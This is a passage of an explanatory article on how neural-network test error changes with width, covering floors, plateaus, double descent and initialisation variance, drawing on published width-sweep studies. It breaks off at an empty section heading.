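# Does test error fall steadily as neural networks get wider? Floors, plateaus and repeated runs in width sweeps

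## What does a width sweep measure, and what counts as a floor or a plateau?

A neural network passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through one or more hidden layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values it receives, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps, over many passes through a set of examples, until the outputs are close to the right answers. Width is the number of units in each hidden layer. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, width is the number of channels, or filters, in each layer.

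Statistics textbooks long advised caution in choosing a network's width, because a network that is too narrow misses the pattern in the data and one that is too wide can memorise noise. But deep learning engineers often make networks as wide as their budget allows. To compare these approaches, an experimenter can run a width sweep, which means training the same network at many widths with the data and training recipe held fixed, then plotting the error on unseen data against width.

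Test error often keeps falling as networks get wider, but some curves go flat, some reach a best width and then climb, and a few rise and fall several times. Telling these cases apart requires careful definitions, because a flat stretch in a small experiment can turn out to be a slow decline in a larger one, and a dip can be due to chance.

### Width, parameters and error

Width and parameter count are different measures of a network's size, and the relation between them depends on depth. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 784 pixels in ten classes. In a network for MNIST with one hidden layer of width h, each hidden unit has 784 weights and a bias, and each of the ten output units has h weights and a bias, so the total is 785h + 10(h + 1) = 795h + 10 parameters. Two more hidden layers of width h would each add h(h + 1) parameters, because every unit in them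 connects to every unit in the layer before, and the total would become 2h² + 797h + 10.

| Width h | Parameters, one hidden layer | Parameters, three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,370 | 6,514 |
| 64 | 50,890 | 59,210 |
| 512 | 407,050 | 932,362 |
| 4,096 | 3,256,330 | 36,818,954 |

The three-layer sizes come from the networks that Johannsen (2026) trained on MNIST in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. From width 512 to 4,096, the parameter count grows 8-fold in the shallow network and about 39-fold in the deeper one. Convolutional networks grow in a similar way to the deeper one, since the number of weights in a layer is the input channels times the output channels times the filter size. Plotting error against parameters instead of width keeps the rises and falls in the same order but stretches the horizontal axis, so a slope or flat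 section on one plot does not carry over to the other.

Training error is the share of training examples that the trained network gets wrong, and test error is the same share on examples not used in training. For tasks with numerical answers, both are instead the mean squared difference between the network's answers and the correct ones. Test loss is the smooth penalty that training reduces, measured on unseen examples. It can rise while test error stays the same, because a network can give the same answers but become more confident in the wrong ones.

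The interpolation threshold is the smallest size at which the trained network fits its training data almost perfectly. Larger networks are overparameterised.

### Seeds, and the three parts of the error

Two runs at the same width give different networks if they use different seeds. The seed is a number that fixes the random initial weights and the random order of the training examples. A point on a sweep is therefore one sample from a distribution of test errors, so a careful experimenter trains several networks at each width.

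For squared error there is an exact account of where the error comes from. Suppose the true answer for an input x is f*(x), and the recorded answer y adds random noise of variance σ². Let f be the network that comes out of training on a random training set with a random seed. Averaged over all that randomness,

E[(f(x) − y)²] = (E[f(x)] − f*(x))² + Var[f(x)] + σ².

The three terms are the squared bias, the variance and the irreducible noise. Bias is the difference between the trained networks' average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how much individual networks' predictions scatter around that average. If the truth is 1.0, the networks average 0.9 with variance 0.04, and the noise variance is 0.01, then the expected error is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. Changing the width does not affect the noise. The share of misclassified images does not split into such a simple sum, so this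 account applies only roughly to most published sweeps.

Learning theory splits error in a similar way. Van Erven (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7*, divides it into approximation error, the gap between the best function in the network family and the best possible function, and estimation error, the further loss from having to choose a function with limited data. He calls these bias and variance, but they are not quite the same as the bias and variance in the formula, because a wide family may contain an excellent function that training never finds.

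Several networks per width also allow two different summaries. Seed-averaged error is the mean of the networks' separate test errors. Ensemble error is the test error of a single predictor whose output is the average of theirs. Say the truth is 1 and two networks answer 0.4 and 0.8. Their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, so the seed-averaged error is 0.20. Their average answer is 0.6, so the ensemble error is 0.16. The missing 0.04 is exactly the mean squared distance of the two networks from their average. Under squared error an ensemble can never do worse than the seed average, and the gap between the two estimates the initialisation variance: how much the outputs differ from seed to seed on the same data. (Its shrinkage with width is the usual explanation of why error falls at all in large networks.)

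### Four shapes

Let E(h) be the test error at width h, averaged over seeds. A floor is a width where E is lower than at the widths on both sides. Elsewhere in machine learning, "floor" often means the irreducible noise, which is the lowest error any model could reach.

A plateau is a range of widths over which E does not measurably change. Whether a sweep shows a plateau depends partly on the experiment, since an improvement of a tenth of a percentage point per doubling of width is undetectable with three seeds and a scatter of half a point. The limiting error is the value that E(h) approaches as h goes to infinity. Nobody can train an infinitely wide network, but theorists can sometimes calculate the limiting error, and experimenters guess at it from their widest runs.

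Invented numbers make the shapes easy to see. Each row gives test error in percent for one imaginary sweep.

| Shape | h = 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 8.0 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Decline to a plateau | 8.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Floor, then rise | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Several peaks | 8.0 | 9.5 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

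In a steady decline, the limiting error is below the last measurement. In a decline to a plateau, it is probably the plateau's value, unless the curve moves again at larger widths. When a curve has a floor and keeps rising after it, the limiting error is higher than the floor, and the best network has a finite width. The row with several peaks also has a floor by this definition, at width 256, between two peaks, but the widest network has a lower error, so a floor does not always mark the best width.

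The first two shapes appear in real sweeps on MNIST. In *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer at widths from 2 to 10,000, on training sets of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 images. For every training set, once the networks fitted their data, test error kept falling up to the largest width.

Johannsen, using three hidden layers, 10,000 images and five seeds per width, found that test error fell from 10.3% at width 8 to 3.3% at width 128, then levelled off at 3.3%, 3.1% and 3.2% for widths 256, 512 and 1,024. It is safer to call this a plateau than a floor at 512, because the difference between 3.1% and 3.2% is ten images out of 10,000, about the size of the scatter between seeds.

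So two experiments on the same dataset gave two different shapes. The recipes differ, and so do the ranges of width.

### Double descent

In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. It falls while the model is too simple for the data, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. The bottom of the U is also a floor, but it occurs at a model size below the interpolation threshold.

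Belkin, Hsu and colleagues extended the curve to larger models in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018, journal version 2019). Their neural network experiment trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images. Training minimised squared error on ten outputs per image, with a target of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. One would expect a network to need about 40,000 parameters to match all 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 targets. A network with h hidden units has 795h + 10 parameters, so it reaches that number at about 50 hidden units. Test error peaked around that size, then fell again as the networks grew. This pattern of a fall, a peak near the interpolation threshold and another fall is called double descent. In the group's experiments, the large models usually had lower test error than the best model on the earlier U-shaped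 part of the curve.

Small networks train unreliably, so below the threshold on that curve, Belkin and colleagues started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, and they averaged five runs. The left half of the plot is therefore not strictly a width sweep, because the runs differ in more than width. Above the threshold they used ordinary random starting weights. When they stopped reusing weights, the results scattered considerably more, but the double descent was still visible.

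In the same work, Belkin and colleagues tested a cleaner case, a random features model, which is a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer and a fitted last layer. With 10,000 training images, the error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Past the peak the error fell steadily, and the infinitely wide version, which they could compute directly, had lower error than every finite one. They explained the fall by smoothness. Many functions pass through the same training points, and a larger model can represent more of them. The fitting procedure picks the one with the smallest weights, which tends to be the smoothest.

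They also warned that the peak occupies a narrow range of sizes, so a sweep that skips that range gives the impression that bigger networks are always better.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, extended the idea to networks like those used in practice. Their best-known sweep varied the width of ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The network's four blocks had k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, with k = 64 for the standard model. The researchers gave 15% of the training images a random wrong label, trained with the Adam optimiser for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data), and repeated each width five times. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak near the threshold, and fell again. The test labels in that plot had the same 15% noise, so this irreducible noise would have given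 even a perfect classifier an error of 15%.

They also built ensembles of five ResNets that decided by majority vote, and voting helped most around the threshold. That fits the view that variance causes the peak, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, because each network had its own draw of wrong labels.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation for the peak in test error. At the threshold, effectively only one network fits the training data, and forcing it to fit even a few wrong labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. A larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find a good one.

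### Effective model complexity

Parameter counts predict the threshold badly. Belkin's count of images times classes applies to squared error, where every output has to match its target. Zero classification error takes many fewer parameters, since the correct output only has to be the largest. Johannsen's networks classified all 10,000 training images correctly at width 32, with 27,562 parameters, compared with the 100,000 given by images times classes.

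Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined size by what a training procedure can fit. The effective model complexity of a procedure T, on data from a distribution D and with a tolerance ε, is the largest number of examples n on which T still reaches an average training error of at most ε:

EMC(T) = max { n : E[training error of T on n examples from D] ≤ ε }.

"Deep Double Descent" defines the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with an average training error of at most ε, set to 0.1 by rule of thumb. A procedure that can fit at most 20,000 photographs has an effective complexity of 20,000, so it is underparameterised on a set of 50,000 and overparameterised on a set of 5,000. The procedure includes the optimiser and the training time, so training for longer raises a network's effective complexity without adding weights. Harder data lowers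 it. Wrong labels and data augmentation (random crops and flips of the images) both take more capacity to fit, and in the experiments both moved the peak in test error towards wider networks.

Nakkiran and colleagues base a conjecture on this definition. If the effective complexity is sufficiently smaller or sufficiently larger than the number of examples, any change that raises it lowers test error. If the two are about equal, raising it may lower or raise test error. They call the conjecture informal. They had no principled way to choose ε, did not define "sufficiently" exactly, and did not fully understand what sets the width of the critical interval.

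### How large is the peak?

The peak is often hard to find when labels are clean. On CIFAR-10 without label noise, Nakkiran and colleagues saw only a plateau around the threshold, which grew into a peak as they added wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and so fewer images of each, a peak appeared with no added noise. OpenAI described the peak without label noise as "smaller and easy to miss" in its summary of the work.

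Later repeats gave similar results. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) repeated Belkin's set-up of 4,000 MNIST images and one hidden layer in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, training ten networks at each width. The peak was very small with the original labels and grew with the share of labels they randomised. They attributed the small peak that remained with the original labels to mislabelled digits in MNIST itself.

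Johannsen's MNIST sweep has no peak. Test error falls across the threshold, from 6.6% at width 16 to 4.6% at width 32. Clean labels could explain this, and so could the grid, which doubles the width at each step and might skip a narrow peak. In a second sweep, on CIFAR-10, Johannsen does report a peak, a test error of 72.4% at 8 channels. Networks of that size classified only 45.8% of their training images correctly, results from the five seeds varied by 17.5 points, and training accuracy did not reach 100% until 32 channels, so this is not a threshold peak. More likely, some of the runs failed to train.

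Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative repeat in *Escaping Parameter Space*. They widened ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 1 to 32 times a base width, with 0%, 10% and 20% label noise and three seeds, to find which part of the network produces the hump. For each width they built a second classifier that ignores the network's final layer and gives an image the majority label of its nearest training images, as measured in the last hidden layer. This nearest-neighbour classifier's error fell steadily with width, while its rate of disagreement with the network rose sharply near the threshold and then fell sharply. So the hump seems to arise in the final layer, while the hidden layers improve throughout. The two quantities together only give an upper bound on the network's error, so the evidence is that the curves have matching shapes, not an exact breakdown of the error. Umar and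 colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. They found that in very wide networks, moderate label noise barely changed the hidden layers but did change the outputs.

### Beyond the threshold

The peak in test error is well established. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), theorists can characterise it rigorously in linear regression, random features and kernel methods, though nonlinear deep networks are more complicated. Experimenters have reproduced it in deep networks, most easily with noisy labels. These results don't settle how test error behaves at widths beyond the peak. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of the theory, states, "Double descent does not say that larger models always generalize better."

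Nakkiran's conjecture predicts that if greater width raises the effective complexity, and the complexity is already well above the number of examples, test error should only go down. A reproducible floor far beyond the threshold would count against the conjecture, although its defenders could argue that the complexity was not yet "sufficiently" large. A plateau would be weaker evidence against it, since a decline too slow to measure looks the same.

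Infinitely wide networks can behave in two quite different ways, so it also matters which limit the curve is approaching. Under the most common way of setting the starting weights, each weight needs to change less as the network widens, because the change is spread over more weights. In the limit, called the lazy regime, the weights barely move from their random starting values. The network then acts as a fixed kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples, using a measure of similarity set by the starting weights. Johannsen measured the approach to this limit on 5,000 MNIST images. The distance the weights moved in training, relative to their starting size, fell from 0.94 at width 32 to 0.08 at width 4,096. It shrank by roughly 30% with each doubling, close to the theoretical rate of one over the square root of the width. Over the same range, test error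 fell from 8.4% to 6.1% and was still falling slightly at the widest network.

The alternative is feature learning, in which the hidden layers change to suit the task. Narrower networks do this to some degree under the ordinary recipe, and theorists know ways of scaling the starting weights and step sizes that preserve it at infinite width. The limiting error of a sweep therefore depends on how the experimenter changes the recipe with width. Under the ordinary recipe, a network may learn useful features at width 500 but barely learn them at width 50,000, so the error may rise on a task where those features matter.

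## Why does test error usually fall with width and then level off?

Past the interpolation threshold, a network already fits its training data, so extra width can barely improve the fit. Test error usually still falls, but by less and less. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (Geiger, Jacot and colleagues, 2019) attributes the fall to the random weights a network starts from. The trained network's answers still depend partly on those weights, which makes them worse on average, and this effect shrinks as the network widens. The paper also predicts how fast the error should approach its limit, so experimenters can test the explanation.

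They worked with N, the number of parameters, which grows roughly as the square of the width h in their deep networks. Scaling as N^(-1/2) therefore corresponds to scaling as 1/h, and N^(-1/4) to 1/√h.

### The cost of a random start

The earlier example of two networks answering 0.4 and 0.8 is a case of a general rule for squared error. Let f be the answer of the network from one seed, f̄ the average answer over all seeds, and f* the truth. For any one input,

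(f − f*)² = (f̄ − f*)² + 2(f̄ − f*)(f − f̄) + (f − f̄)².

Now average over seeds. The middle term vanishes, because f − f̄ averages to zero by construction. Averaging over test inputs as well gives

seed-averaged error − ensemble error = mean of (f − f̄)² = initialisation variance.

The ensemble in this formula contains every possible seed. A real ensemble of K networks still has 1/K of the variance, so averaging 20 networks removes 95% of the penalty. If extra width halves the variance, it also halves the penalty. The error then falls by the same amount as the penalty, provided the average answer f̄ stays the same, but in some sweeps f̄ changes with width.

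Classification error has no such identity, but Geiger and colleagues argued for an approximate one. In a network that sorts images into two classes by the sign of its output, the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the output is zero. If a new seed changes the output by δf, the boundary shifts by roughly δf divided by the steepness of the output at that point. Some shifts correct mistakes and others add them, and to first order these effects cancel on average. The remaining effect is proportional to the square of the shift. It raises the error when the average network's boundary is already close to the best one, because a move in either direction then does harm. The researchers checked this by averaging K networks of about 16,000 parameters each. As K grew, the boundary's shift fell as 1/√K and the excess error as 1/K.

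The remaining question is why the scatter should shrink with width. Their answer uses the neural tangent kernel, the measure of similarity that governs very wide networks:

Θ(x, x′) = Σₖ ∂f(x)/∂θₖ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₖ,

where the sum runs over all N parameters θₖ. It is large when the same small changes in the weights would move the outputs for x and x′ together, so that a training step on x also changes the answer for x′.

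At the start of training, the kernel is a sum of contributions from many random units. By the central limit theorem, its fluctuations from seed to seed shrink as 1/√h, where h is the width, or as N^(-1/4), where N is the number of parameters. The kernel also drifts during training, but only by an amount of order 1/h, which is smaller than the random fluctuations in a wide network. Because the trained output depends on the kernel, it also fluctuates by order N^(-1/4). Error grows with the square of this fluctuation, so the excess error is of order N^(-1/2). To leading order, doubling the width halves the excess.

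Geiger and colleagues described these steps as scaling arguments, not proofs. They also set aside the randomness of the function a network computes before training, whose spread does not shrink with width. Training mostly erases this function near the training points, and they judged the remainder negligible with 10,000 images. Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated the mean and spread of test loss over random initializations for infinitely wide networks, and compared the results with finite networks on handwritten digits, photographs and particle detector readings. Both quantities changed with the size of the training set, but their ratio settled to a constant once the set was large enough, at both infinite and finite width. So some dependence on the initialization remains at any width, and more data reduces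 it only in proportion to the mean loss.

Later theory supports the 1/h law for lazy networks. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* that the finite-width penalty for these networks is of order 1/h and strictly positive once h is large enough, so a sufficiently wide one does worse on average than its infinitely wide counterpart.

Kim (2026), in *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, found a 1/h correction to the test error of random features models with a fixed training set and a fixed positive ridge penalty. The predictor inverts the sum of the kernel and a constant γ set by the penalty, so a weak penalty amplifies small fluctuations in the kernel. If the kernel averages 0.02 in one direction and fluctuates by 0.01, the relative effect is about 0.01/1.02, or 1%, when γ = 1, but 0.01/0.03, or 33%, when γ = 0.01. Kim's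 approximation lost accuracy when the penalty was too weak for the width. Whether a sweep has entered the smooth 1/h decline therefore depends on the penalty as well as the width.

### The MNIST fit

Geiger and colleagues tested the prediction on a simplified version of MNIST. Five-layer networks had to judge whether a digit was even or odd from just ten numbers per image, the image's coordinates along the ten directions in which MNIST images vary most. The researchers trained on 10,000 images and tested on 50,000, with 20 runs per size. The loss function penalised each answer until it had the right sign by a set margin, and they used no weight decay. Test error peaked at the interpolation threshold and then declined slowly. They fitted the decline with

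test error = 0.054 + 6.4 N^(-1/2) − 49 N^(-3/4).

The limiting error is therefore 5.4%. At N = 100,000 the other two terms are 0.0202 and −0.0087, which put the error about 1.2 percentage points above the limit. At N = 1,000,000 the gap is about 0.5 points. The table applies the formula to more values of N, each four times the last, so the width roughly doubles at each step.

| Parameters N | Points above the limit | Fitted test error | Gain from the last doubling of width |
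|---|---|---|---|
| 62,500 | 1.32 | 6.72% | – |
| 250,000 | 0.84 | 6.24% | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 5.89% | 0.36 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.27 | 5.67% | 0.22 |
| 16,000,000 | 0.14 | 5.54% | 0.12 |

The formula fails badly for small networks. As networks shrink, its predicted error peaks near N = 17,000 and then falls, dropping below the limit under about 3,400 parameters. The error of real networks does not fall this way as they shrink. The formula predicts a peak because it keeps only the first two terms of a series, and the second term is already large at N = 100,000, where it cancels more than 40% of the first.

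The reasoning behind the formula also fails near the threshold, N*. A network that can only just fit its data with the required margin does so by producing very large outputs, and the researchers argued that output size grows as 1/(N − N*). Larger outputs fluctuate more, which gives a second explanation for the peak in test error.

The limiting error in the formula is a fitted number, and a curve with an adjustable limit can fit the data with several different exponents. Geiger and colleagues had a better check on the exponent because they measured single networks and 20-network ensembles separately and could plot the difference without guessing a limit. When they fitted the exponent for that difference, they got −0.42 instead of the predicted −0.5, and the power relating error to boundary shift was 2.5 instead of 2. They reasonably attributed the discrepancies to the correction terms, but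 the experiment is better evidence that the variance penalty shrinks smoothly than that it shrinks at exactly the predicted rate.

The table also shows how a steady decline can look like a plateau. If a network misclassifies 5.9% of images, its measured error on 10,000 test images, the usual number for MNIST, has a standard error of about 0.24 points. Doubling the width from a million parameters lowers the error by 0.22 points, and the next doubling lowers it by 0.12. Even with 50,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.1 points. Averaging over seeds and comparing networks on the same images both make the measurement more precise, but after a few more doublings the gain is again too small to detect. The plateau in Johannsen's three-layer sweep could be a decline of this kind.

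### What is left after averaging

If initialisation variance causes the decline, the error of an ensemble should hardly fall with width. Geiger and colleagues averaged the outputs of 20 networks at each size on the MNIST task, and the error was nearly constant from just past the threshold. This is the best evidence for the variance account.

The curve was nearly flat but had a shallow floor, because ensembles of networks slightly larger than the threshold had a little less error than ensembles of much larger ones.

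The floor was more pronounced in convolutional networks. The group trained networks with three convolutional layers on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, varying the number of channels per layer from 2 to 2,048, again with 20 runs per width. The threshold lay between 24 and 28 channels. At 40 to 64 channels, single networks classified on average about 67% to 72% of test images correctly, while ensembles of the same networks reached 80.5% to 80.7%. The ensembles did best at 64 channels, two to three times the threshold width. Single networks did best at 1,280 channels, with an average accuracy of about 77.5%.

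The ensemble also needed less computation. A 1,280-channel network has about 400 times as many weights between its convolutional layers as a 64-channel one, so the twenty small networks together had roughly a twentieth as many as the large network, and they beat it by three points. Geiger and colleagues concluded that, for a given amount of computation, it is best to train several networks of intermediate size and average their outputs.

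That advice has limits. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves that, for a fixed total number of random features, putting them all in one model always gives the lowest error if the ridge penalty is optimal. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained without weight decay, so the ensemble's advantage may have come partly from making up for missing regularisation. The theorem doesn't settle this, though, because random feature models have fixed hidden layers, and the floor seems to depend on hidden layers that change during training.

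The gap in test error between a finite network and the infinite-width limit has two parts. The first is the variance penalty, which is the error of a single network minus that of the ensemble. The second is the change in the ensemble's own error as width grows, since the average answer f̄ can also change. Geiger and colleagues estimated that the second part is also of order N^(-1/2), so it shrinks no faster than the variance penalty, and it can have either sign. In their single-network sweeps, the variance penalty was always larger. Averaging over networks removes that penalty and leaves the second part visible. In 2019 they suggested that the second part might come from the kernel's drift during training, meaning that networks of moderate width learn some useful features that very wide ones do not.

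A year later they had a more specific explanation. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, trained networks whose prediction was

F(x) = α [f(x) − f₀(x)],

where f₀ is the untrained network's output and α is a number that the experimenter chooses. If α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to produce the right answers, and training is lazy. If α is small, the weights have to travel far and the hidden layers change. The crossover occurs where α is of order 1/√h, so the product α√h controls which regime a network is in.

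An ordinary sweep holds α fixed, so going from 100 units to 10,000 multiplies α√h by ten and pushes the network towards lazy training. If feature learning works better on the task, the ensemble gets worse as width grows, and the curve has a floor. When the researchers held α√h fixed instead, the ensemble's error was essentially independent of width.

The pattern across tasks fits too. In the 2020 experiments, feature learning gave lower error for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and slightly lower error for fully connected networks on the ten-number version of MNIST. These are the two settings where the 2019 sweeps had a floor, strong in one and shallow in the other. On ordinary MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, fully connected networks did better when lazy, and the same reasoning predicts no floor of this kind. The match is still indirect, because the later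 experiments used a smoother activation function, a different loss and a two-class version of CIFAR-10. (Whether a single finite network, and not just an ensemble, can beat the infinitely wide one depends on how large this effect is next to the variance penalty.)

### The same law when features change

The tangent kernel argument applies to lazy networks, which are a poor model of most networks in use, but the variance also falls as 1/h without laziness. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues trained 20 networks on Fashion-MNIST at each combination of width and α, and found this decline in the variance of the output in both regimes. To see it in the lazy regime, they had to cut the training set to 1,000 images, because 10,000 would have required much wider networks. At extremely small values of α√h, both the variance and the test error blew up, which they left unexplained.

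The shared law probably arises because the output of a network with one hidden layer, in the scaling that preserves feature learning, is an average over its units. An average over h random units fluctuates by about 1/√h, whether or not training has moved them. *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* (Descours and Lacour, October 2026) proves a general version of this for networks with one hidden layer. Under stochastic gradient descent, any quantity that depends smoothly on the network's weights, including its outputs and its loss, deviates from its infinite-width value by an amount of order 1/√h, and the deviations follow a bell curve.

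This result concerns the loss of a single run, whereas the variance penalty is an average over runs. In the identity for squared error, the middle term 2(f̄ − f*)(f − f̄) averages to zero over runs, but in a single run it is of order 1/√h. Making a network 100 times wider therefore reduces the scatter of its test loss 10-fold, but it reduces the variance penalty, whose decline lowers the average test error, 100-fold. In very wide networks, the systematic gain from more width is smaller than the difference between two seeds, so a sweep with one run per width will show bumps and dips.

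There is some experimental support for this in deep networks. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) compares finite networks with their infinite-width limit under a recipe that preserves feature learning at any width. The finite networks' predictions fluctuated by about 1/√h around the limit, and their test loss was higher than the limit's.

### Redundant units and repeatable boundaries

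In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) studied the last hidden layer to find out what the extra units in a wide network do, if they neither fit the data better nor fit noise. They took trained networks whose last hidden layer had 512 units (1,024 for CIFAR-100), kept a random subset of those units, and switched off the rest without retraining. They repeated this with 500 random subsets for each subset size.

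Doimo and colleagues found that a network that kept only a subset of its last-layer units did about as well as a full network built with that many units in its last layer, provided the subset was large enough. The critical size was about 50 units for the even-or-odd MNIST task, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. Subsets above that size still classified almost all training images correctly. A linear formula could reconstruct the full layer's activity from such a subset almost perfectly, and the small errors were uncorrelated, like independent measurement noise. The researchers called these subsets clones. They proposed that as a network gets wider, it first uses new units to represent new features of the data, and that once it has enough, further units repeat features it already has and the output averages over the copies.

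Clones appeared only when the researchers trained with weight decay and continued until the training error reached zero. Without weight decay, the same network on CIFAR-10 had no clones. Widening only the last layer of a narrow convolutional network did not reduce test error.

This account resembles the variance account, except that the ensemble is inside a single network. Doimo and colleagues found that the excess error fell as h^(-1/2), so that doubling the width removes about 29% of it, whereas Geiger and colleagues predicted a 1/h decline, which would remove 50%. Doimo's group pointed to the difference in training, since they used weight decay and Geiger's group did not. That may be right, but their own reasoning does not explain the slower rate. Averaging over independent copies makes the noise in the output fall as h^(-1/2), and if error grows with the square of that noise, as Geiger's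 group argued, the excess error should fall as 1/h. Part of the disagreement may come from the estimate of the limit, for which Doimo's group used an ensemble of 20 of their widest networks. Both groups found a decline that flattens, but the exponent is less certain than either group made it look.

The shrinking variance also shows up in decision boundaries. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of networks that differed only in their seed. They sampled 2,500 points on the plane through three randomly chosen training images and measured the share of points that both networks assigned to the same class, averaged over 500 such planes. Two standard ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent agreed on about 84% of points. Among convolutional networks, wider ones agreed more.

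They then repeated Nakkiran's width sweep of ResNet18, with clean training labels and with 20% random ones. Agreement between runs was high for the narrowest and widest networks but broke down around the threshold, near k = 10, where the boundaries split into many small fragments that changed from run to run. With clean labels, test error did not peak but agreement still dipped, so agreement is a more sensitive sign of the threshold than test error.

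The narrowest networks learn similar decision boundaries and are wrong in the same places, so their error is mostly bias. High agreement between networks therefore does not imply low error. The widest networks also learn similar boundaries, but theirs are accurate.

Somepalli and colleagues also measured the distance from images to the edge of their class region. Beyond the threshold, this distance grew with width, even for mislabelled training images. The patches of wrong answers around those images therefore got larger while test error fell, so shrinking patches cannot explain the fall. Most of the error at the peak must instead come from unstable fragments that the network does not need in order to fit the data.

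### How wide is wide enough?

The width at which a sweep levels off depends on the amount of training data. Atanasov and colleagues trained three-layer networks to fit quadratic and higher-degree polynomials, a task for which they could calculate the infinite-width error. For each setting, they trained 400 networks, using 20 random training sets and 20 random starts for each set. Networks of width 1,000 matched the error of the infinitely wide network when there were few training examples, but had higher error when there were more. For lazy networks, averaging over the 20 starts removed most of this gap.

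Test error falls with width while initialisation variance is a large part of it, and levels off once that variance is small compared with the limiting error. On this task the limiting error falls as 1/n², where n is the number of training examples, while the variance stays near 1/h, where h is the width. The two are equal when n is about √h, up to a constant, and measurements of the point where variance made up half the error agreed with this. The width needed grows as n², so with twice as many examples a network has to be about four times as wide before its finite width stops mattering. The exponent is specific to this task. Feature learning delayed the point at which variance became the larger part of the error, and lowered the error on both sides of that point.

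Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) generalise such results in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. When the dataset is fixed and the width h is very large, the gap between the loss and its infinite-width limit shrinks as 1/h for almost any architecture or dataset, because the limit exists and the loss varies smoothly around it. They call this variance-limited scaling. They tested it with deep fully connected and convolutional networks on real datasets, computing the infinite-width loss separately for each instead of fitting it as Geiger's group did. The results closely matched the predicted exponent. However, the training sets had only about 100 examples, which put every network far into the overparameterised range.

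The opposite case is resolution-limited scaling, in which data is plentiful and the network is too small to make full use of it. Extra parameters let the network divide the input space into finer pieces, and the loss falls as a power of N, the number of parameters. The exponent depends on d, the number of dimensions along which the data really varies. For networks that are linear within each piece, Bahri and colleagues expect a loss proportional to N^(-4/d). If d is 12, the exponent is −1/3, and halving the loss takes eight times as many parameters. The formula agreed well with their experiments on artificial data, where they could set d, but the relation was less clear on standard image datasets.

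*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) shows that in solvable models, either the data or the model is always the bottleneck. Adding more of whichever is the bottleneck brings gains at a rate that depends on the task, while adding more of the other brings only a 1/h or 1/n correction. In a width sweep on a fixed dataset, the bottleneck can shift from width to data, and test error then levels off. Not every network goes through these stages.

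The widest networks that Doimo and colleagues trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, had not reached the width at which added units become clones of existing ones. Even with a last layer of 8,192 units, four times the standard size, the networks misclassified about 8% of their training images, and the researchers found no clones. Switching off part of that layer raised the error more steeply than it did on the smaller datasets, which suggests that its units still had different functions.

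## How can a real floor be told from chance variation between runs?

Once networks are wide, doubling the width again may lower test error by only about a tenth of a percentage point, and two networks that are identical except for their seed can easily differ by more than that. A dip in a measured curve may therefore be a real floor, or it may come from a single network whose seed happened to give a low error.

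### How many floors does noise produce?

Suppose width has no effect on test error, and the measured errors scatter independently and by the same amount around a flat curve. Any point with a neighbour on each side then has a 1/3 probability of being a local minimum, because each of the three points is equally likely to be the lowest. A sweep over ten widths has eight such points, so on average it contains 8/3, or about 2.7, false floors. The chance that it contains none is about 1 in 7,000, because the ten errors would have to rise to a single peak and then fall.

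The number of false floors does not depend on the size of the noise, so training five networks per width instead of one makes them shallower but no less common.

The depth of a dip is more informative. If the true curve is flat, the lowest of ten independent plotted points lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below it. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 points and each plotted point averages five runs. The standard deviation of a plotted point is then 0.2/√5, or 0.09 points, so the lowest one is on average 0.14 points too low. In eight sweeps out of ten, it also falls between the two ends of the sweep, where a floor would be.

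Chance variation between runs can also hide a real decline in test error. If doubling the width lowers the true error by 0.12 points and the standard deviation between runs is 0.15 points, the wider network will look worse about 29% of the time with one run per width, and about 10% of the time when five runs per width are averaged.

### Where does the scatter come from?

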